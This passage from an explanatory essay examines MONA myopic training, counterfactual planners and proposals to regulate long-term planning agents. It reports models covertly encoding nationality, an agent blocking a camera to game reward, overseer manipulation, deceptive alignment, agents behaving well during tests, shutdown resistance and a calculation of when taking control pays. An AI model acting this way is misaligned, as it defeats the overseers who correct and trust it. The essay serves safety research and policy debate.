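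MONA models scored about 0.4. Models given ordinary training scored well above that, although the monitor found almost nothing to penalise. To check what these models were using, the researchers changed only the nationality on each application. The MONA models' scores barely changed, but the ordinary models' scores fell sharply because their training had taught them to use nationality covertly.

The monitor's role is less clear. In one run, the researchers accidentally reversed its sign, so it rewarded references to nationality. The ordinary model still didn't mention nationality and still used it covertly. The researchers suspect that the model already tended to avoid discussing nationality before this training. The experiment shows that rewarding later results can create a hidden channel between two steps, but it is weak evidence that penalties from a monitor cause a model to hide things.

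The remaining setting was a small grid containing two boxes, a hole and a camera. The agent earned 1 for each box it pushed into the hole and lost 0.01 for every move. The researchers wanted it to push in one box, at which point the camera would detect the box and end the episode. But the agent could first block the camera with a box, then push both boxes into the hole. Episodes lasted at most 50 moves, so the extra moves could never reduce the reward by more than 0.5, and getting the second box in always increased the total.

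The researchers based the approval term on a policy that pushed in exactly one box, and calculated that policy's expected reward from each position. Blocking the camera earned no extra approval, because that policy would never push in a second box. They then varied the *optimisation horizon*, the number of steps over which the agent maximised reward, from one step to the whole episode. With a horizon of one, which is MONA, the agent behaved as intended. As the horizon grew, the agent began to block the camera, at first only when it started in positions where the exploit took few moves. With a long enough horizon, it did so from nearly every starting position.

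Random errors in the approval made the agent less competent, so it needed a longer horizon to do the task. This narrowed but didn't eliminate the range of horizons long enough to be useful and short enough to be safe. Lindner gave 5 to 15 steps as a typical range. When the researchers made the camera harder to block, longer horizons became safe. An agent that had been exploiting the camera unlearned the habit during MONA training.

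Random errors are a mild test, though. Lindner accepts that an overseer who makes the same kind of mistake every time would cause more trouble. The researchers also knew what the exploit in the grid was and how many moves it took. A designer who didn't know this would have to guess at a safe horizon.

The team tried one more environment, a series of auctions in which two agents could have earned more by taking turns to win at low prices. Under ordinary training, the agents sometimes explored this strategy but never settled on it, so MONA had no exploit to prevent.

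### When approval comes from results

An overseer could try out each action instead of forecasting its effects. In another version of the loan experiment, a fixed copy of the language model read each rewritten application and made the decision, and the researchers used the result as approval for the rewriting. Although training still optimised only one step, the model learned to pass on nationality covertly, because applications that did so now earned higher approval immediately.

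The same thing would happen in the shop if the owner simulated the next ten years and based her approval on the simulated books. The program would change the accounts, because that would earn $51,900 of approval. The short horizon wouldn't prevent this, because the later reward would already be part of the present one.

In the extreme case, approval equals the discounted value of the next situation under the best policy, and the MONA objective becomes

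r + γV(s′)

When approval perfectly forecasts future reward, the agent maximises the quantity in the Bellman equation, so it behaves exactly as ordinary reinforcement learning would have taught it to. Farquhar and colleagues prove this to show that MONA can find the best policy if the approval is good enough. But if the reward is faulty, perfect forecasts of it bring back every exploit. They also prove that if approval reflects how well an expert would do from the next situation, the trained agent earns at least as much reward as the expert.

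Most practical methods fall between an independent judgement and a copy of the outcome. Farquhar and colleagues rank six of them, roughly from safest to least safe:

| How the overseer sets her approval | What can go wrong |
|---|---|
| She asks whether the action would help her finish the task herself | She rejects good plans that she couldn't carry out |
| She predicts how useful the action will be to the agent | She misjudges some plans |
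| She relies on a prediction market or a research team | They foresee a high reward and don't mention that it comes from an exploit |
| She finishes the task in a simulator and uses her score | The agent leads her into completing an exploit without noticing |
| The agent finishes the task in a simulator | It uses any exploit that works there |
| The agent finishes the task in the real world | The method is ordinary reinforcement learning again |

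Better forecasting can make approval less safe. Filan points out that an overseer who doesn't foresee the extra reward won't approve the first step of an exploit, and one who understands the whole plan will reject it. The danger comes from an overseer who can tell that an action will lead to a high reward but not how. Lindner thinks this combination is uncommon when a person imagines the consequences, but he agrees that a prediction market could produce it. Filan's example is an AI that sets up a company or another program to pursue some target. The overseer may correctly expect the company or program to hit the target without knowing what it will do along the way.

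Feedback based on outcomes can also correct an overseer's mistakes. Some researchers have proposed showing people the simulated results of an AI's advice before they rate it, so that flattery receives less reward. Farquhar and colleagues accept that this can remedy single-step exploits but argue that it encourages multi-step ones. Anderson and colleagues' proposal to reward chatbots for users' later well-being involves the same trade-off.

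*MONA* left open how quickly safety declines as approval comes to depend on outcomes. A follow-up, *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (2026), uses the same camera grid to study approval that a system has learned. It repeats the warning that MONA's protection may weaken as this dependence grows, until the method is no different from ordinary training. Grid experiments can show where the protection fails when designers already know the exploit, but they can't show what approval from people would be like over days of work by a language-model agent. Lindner named more realistic tests as the follow-up he most wanted.

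### What remains unsolved

MONA does not prevent exploits that fit into a single step. In the programming experiment, some models wrote code that recognised each expected test and returned the matching answer, and the researchers used the length penalty to discourage this. They argue that such exploits are easier to spot because a person has to judge only one step.

How much this helps depends on the size of a step. The owner can probably follow what the shop program did in an hour-long step, but if a step lasts a month, the program could change the accounts and collect the extra reward within that one step. Lindner would choose the longest step in which the agent can't cause a catastrophe or set up a plan that people couldn't reverse. For a very capable system, that step might be too short for useful work.

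Agents trained with MONA also miss good strategies that the overseer can't foresee. AlphaGo, for example, would probably not have learned to play Move 37 this way. Lindner still expects MONA to produce agents that outperform their overseers, because people can often recognise a good research proposal that they wouldn't have thought of. Filan suggested measuring the loss by training a Go program with a strong amateur's estimates of each position as approval, then seeing how far it surpasses the amateur. Go would suit this test because its rules define winning exactly, so any loss of strength would come from the method and not from a flaw in the reward.

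Shortening an agent's horizon doesn't consistently improve or worsen its behaviour. Farquhar and colleagues give an example with two paths and no approval. One path gives rewards of 1, then −10, then 100, and the other gives −1, then 10, then −100.

| Steps the agent counts | Total on the first path | Total on the second path | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | −1 | First |
| 2 | −9 | 9 | Second |
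| 3 | 91 | −91 | First |

The one-step agent finds the best path by luck, and would choose a worse one if it looked one step further ahead. A myopic agent could similarly take the first step of an exploit because that step happened to earn a high reward. Farquhar and colleagues think this is much less dangerous than an agent searching for exploits, because harmful long-term plans that look good at every stage should be hard to find by accident. Lindner says that proving anything like this would require assumptions about the environment, and that the team found none it was really happy with.

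MONA changes only what one stage of training rewards. If a model has picked up a long-term goal from its original training text or an earlier stage, MONA won't reinforce that goal, but it may not remove it either. A deceptively aligned model could seek the overseer's approval until it had an opportunity to act on its own goal.

The team didn't recommend MONA for the systems of early 2025. They thought developers could still detect and correct most reward hacking, so better monitoring was worth trying first. They saw MONA as preparation for systems whose plans people can't evaluate.

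### Ngo's objection

Richard Ngo argued against myopic training in 2020, before MONA existed. As Filan retells the argument, an overseer decides whether to approve an action by imagining what will follow and judging whether she likes it, and an agent can exploit her imagination just as it can exploit a real reward.

Suppose an AI is writing a book one paragraph at a time. The overseer reads the opening, imagines the finished book and expects it to sell well, but she doesn't notice that it will be propaganda in favour of AI. She approves the opening, so training that counts only her immediate approval still rewards the first step of a long manipulation.

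Lindner accepts that a policy of this kind could earn the highest possible approval, but argues that training is unlikely to find it. Training changes a model gradually, and the model would have to stumble on opening moves that mislead the overseer before approval could reinforce them. He thinks the objection is strongest for a model that already plans to manipulate its overseer.

Filan answered with a deliberately unrealistic story in which small steps are enough to make MONA fail. An AI that designs chemicals happens to make a slightly intoxicating one. The overseer imagines taking it, expects to feel pleased and gives it a slightly higher score. A stronger version then scores higher still. Lindner agreed that MONA would fail here and said the outcome was leaking into the approval.

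The theorem does not rule out an incentive to influence approval, so Ngo's objection is consistent with it. The objection shows that MONA makes safety depend on the overseer's forecasts, and the disagreement is about how often those forecasts would lead the overseer to reward small moves in a bad direction. Random noise in a grid provides little evidence about how often this would happen. Lindner suggests studying the biases in people's ratings of chatbot replies, since training on ratings of single replies is already close to MONA.

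### Planning a fixed number of steps

A designer who can write the planning procedure directly doesn't need to shape it through rewards. Holtman (2021), in *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems*, describes an agent that acts for an unlimited time but plans only N steps ahead. At each step it builds a model of the future that stops after N steps, finds the best policy within that model, and takes that policy's first action in the real world. It then builds a new model from the state it has reached.

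Holtman calls this "counterfactual" because the model is wrong on purpose. The real future continues after step N and the modelled one doesn't. He lists three safety advantages:

- The agent never invests in a new capability that pays off only after more than N steps, which makes its actions easier to interpret.
- Designers can make mistakes about how much it should value events in the far future, because those events don't affect its choices.
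- If people ever had to fight the agent, they could exploit its failure to look further ahead.

The planner works much like the moving window that Lattimore and Hutter criticised. Unlike an agent with a deadline, it always has another N steps to consider, so it can keep putting off collecting a growing prize.

An agent that plans only N steps ahead can still build up influence well beyond that horizon. Suppose a program that runs shops plans 52 weeks ahead, and each branch it opens earns enough in 40 weeks to pay for another. Opening a branch is then always worthwhile within the 52 weeks. If nothing limited the growth, the number of branches would at least double every 40 weeks and exceed 8,000 after ten years, even though the program never planned that far ahead. The limit prevents investments that take more than N steps to pay off, but it allows any number of quicker ones in succession.

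Holtman's agent has no approval term, so nothing guides it towards results beyond step N. Farquhar and colleagues describe a mixed version that maximises reward over the next few steps and uses the overseer's approval to estimate the value of everything after that. Such an agent could pay for a staff course that takes 40 weeks to recover its cost, even if it counted only four weeks of reward directly. It could also find exploits that fit within those four weeks.

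A short planning horizon doesn't stop an agent from resisting a shutdown that would cost it reward within N steps. To address this, Holtman designed a separate agent with a stop button, a maximum running time and a mechanism that stops it if its expected score gets too high. The model it plans with leaves out all three, so the agent has no direct reason to prevent them from working. Holtman acknowledges that it can still have indirect reasons. For instance, an agent that planned to threaten people might find that its threats worked better once it had blocked access to the button.

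These designs need a planner that is separate from what the agent has learned about the world, with a number N that someone can set. A language model has no such setting. Developers can limit how long it runs, but it can still write a ten-year plan in one reply.

### The case for forbidding long-term planners

Cohen, Kolt and colleagues (2024), in *Regulating advanced artificial agents*, published in the journal *Science*, propose a legal limit instead. It concerns what they call *long-term planning agents*. The argument runs roughly as follows:

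1. An agent that maximises reward over a long period does worse if people withhold the reward.
2. Removing people's control would prevent this. A capable enough agent therefore has an incentive to do so if it gets the opportunity, and to deceive people where that helps.
3. Other long-term planners have the same incentive, even if they don't learn from rewards, because people could also interfere with their plans.
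4. Tests are unlikely to reveal this tendency in a sufficiently capable agent.
5. Developers should therefore not be allowed to build sufficiently capable long-term planners, and governments should strictly control the resources needed to build them.

A simple calculation shows why the first two premises concern long horizons. Suppose an agent can earn 1 a week, but people withhold the reward in one week out of five. Trying to take control costs 10 whether or not it works. Success brings the full reward every week, and failure brings nothing. Over T weeks, cooperating is worth 0.8T and an attempt with probability p of success is worth pT − 10. The agent gains by trying only if

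p > 0.8 + 10/T

Trying to take control is never worthwhile for an agent that counts 50 weeks or fewer. If it counts 520 weeks, trying is worthwhile when its chance of success is above about 82%. A longer horizon makes little further difference, because the required chance never falls below 80%. An agent that loses little by cooperating should take control only when it is very likely to succeed, so "if it gets the opportunity" is an important condition.

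That caution also supports the fourth premise, because an agent that waits for a good opportunity will behave well until it has one. Osogami (2025) adds in *AI Agents Should be Regulated Based on the Extent of Their Autonomous Operations* that an agent may recognise a test and behave harmlessly until it is over, and that a realistic test in the outside world could itself cause irreversible harm.

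Thorstad's earlier objection could also be raised against the second premise, since an incentive doesn't show how an agent with many other values would behave. But the proposal requires only that some long-term planners would be dangerous and that nobody could reliably tell which. Evidence that most such planners cared about people's wishes would weaken the case for a ban only if it came mainly from sources other than the tests questioned in the fourth premise.

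Under the fourth premise, good behaviour in tests never counts as evidence of safety, so no amount of testing could justify lifting the ban. That would require another kind of evidence, such as a reliable reading of an agent's goals from its internal activity. Researchers have identified plans for a few moves of Sokoban or chess this way, but that is far short of identifying a ten-year goal.

It is also hard to define which systems the ban should cover. A regulator can measure how well a system plans more easily than it can identify the system's goals. A rule based on planning ability alone could forbid an AI service that wrote ten-year plans on request but didn't have the goal of getting them carried out. It might also forbid a MONA agent that had become good at long projects through its overseer's forecasts. If the rule covered only systems with long-term goals, a developer could claim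 that its system had none, and the regulator would struggle to disprove this.

### Computing power as a legal test

Cohen and colleagues propose treating a system as "dangerously capable" if its developers used enough resources in training to make dangerous abilities possible. Osogami objects that they don't say how much is enough, and that the only specific criterion they offer is training compute, the amount of calculation used to train a system. Training compute has been a fairly good guide to the abilities of language models with similar designs, but it is a worse guide to those of agents that gain much of their ability by searching and reasoning while they run.

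Osogami gives several reasons why counting the computation an agent uses while running wouldn't solve this. Researchers know less about how ability grows with this kind of computation. Many copies of an agent can work on one problem in parallel, and an agent can store the results of one run for use in another. An agent can also learn from a long search, then reach the same answer later with hardly any computation.

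Existing rules have nonetheless relied on training compute. Under the European Union's AI Act, regulators presume that a general-purpose model has "high impact capabilities" if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. The provider then has extra duties, such as supplying technical documentation. Training compute was also central to the US executive order on AI that President Biden signed in October 2023 and President Trump later repealed. Neither rule's compute threshold depends on how far ahead a system plans. These two examples and Osogami's 2025 account don't establish whether any other law in force in 2026 refers to planning horizon.

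### Limiting how long agents act alone

Osogami would regulate agents by how many actions they take in a row without a person's involvement. He argues that designers can exclude actions that are dangerous by themselves, such as launching a weapon, but can't be sure that thousands of harmless-looking actions will be safe in combination. Regulators can count actions, whereas nobody can observe the whole state of the world that those actions affect.

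In its simplest form, the rule allows an agent to take T actions in a row once there is good evidence that all sequences of T − 1 actions carry very low risk. After T actions the agent has to stop or consult a person. The count could leave out steps with negligible outside effects, such as writing one word of reasoning, and include purchases, messages and commands to machines. Developers would submit three things to a regulator:

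- a description of the actions that the agent may take by itself
- the longest sequence allowed before a person has to intervene, with an explanation of how they count it
- evidence that shorter sequences are safe

When several agents work together, the regulator would count their connected actions together, so that developers couldn't avoid the limit by splitting a job among agents. Osogami has no solution for agents that cooperate by chance. He intends the rule to slow the growth of autonomy, and presents it as a starting point that would supplement limits on compute.

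The proposal is more precise than a ban on long-term planners, but it depends on safety changing gradually with the length of the action sequence. The camera grid casts doubt on this, because an agent starting from a given position could behave perfectly as its optimisation horizon grew, then switch to the exploit as soon as the horizon was long enough. Similarly, tests of 99 actions might not reveal a plan that needed 100. Osogami mentions that an agent could act harmlessly until a set date, and it would pass every test that ended before then.

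Human checks help only if people use them to review the whole plan. If the shop's owner approves the program's work after every 100 actions without reading it, the program can still carry out a 300-action plan with three approvals. A short sequence of actions can also have long-lasting effects. The program could sign a ten-year lease on every empty shop in the street and stay well within its action limit.
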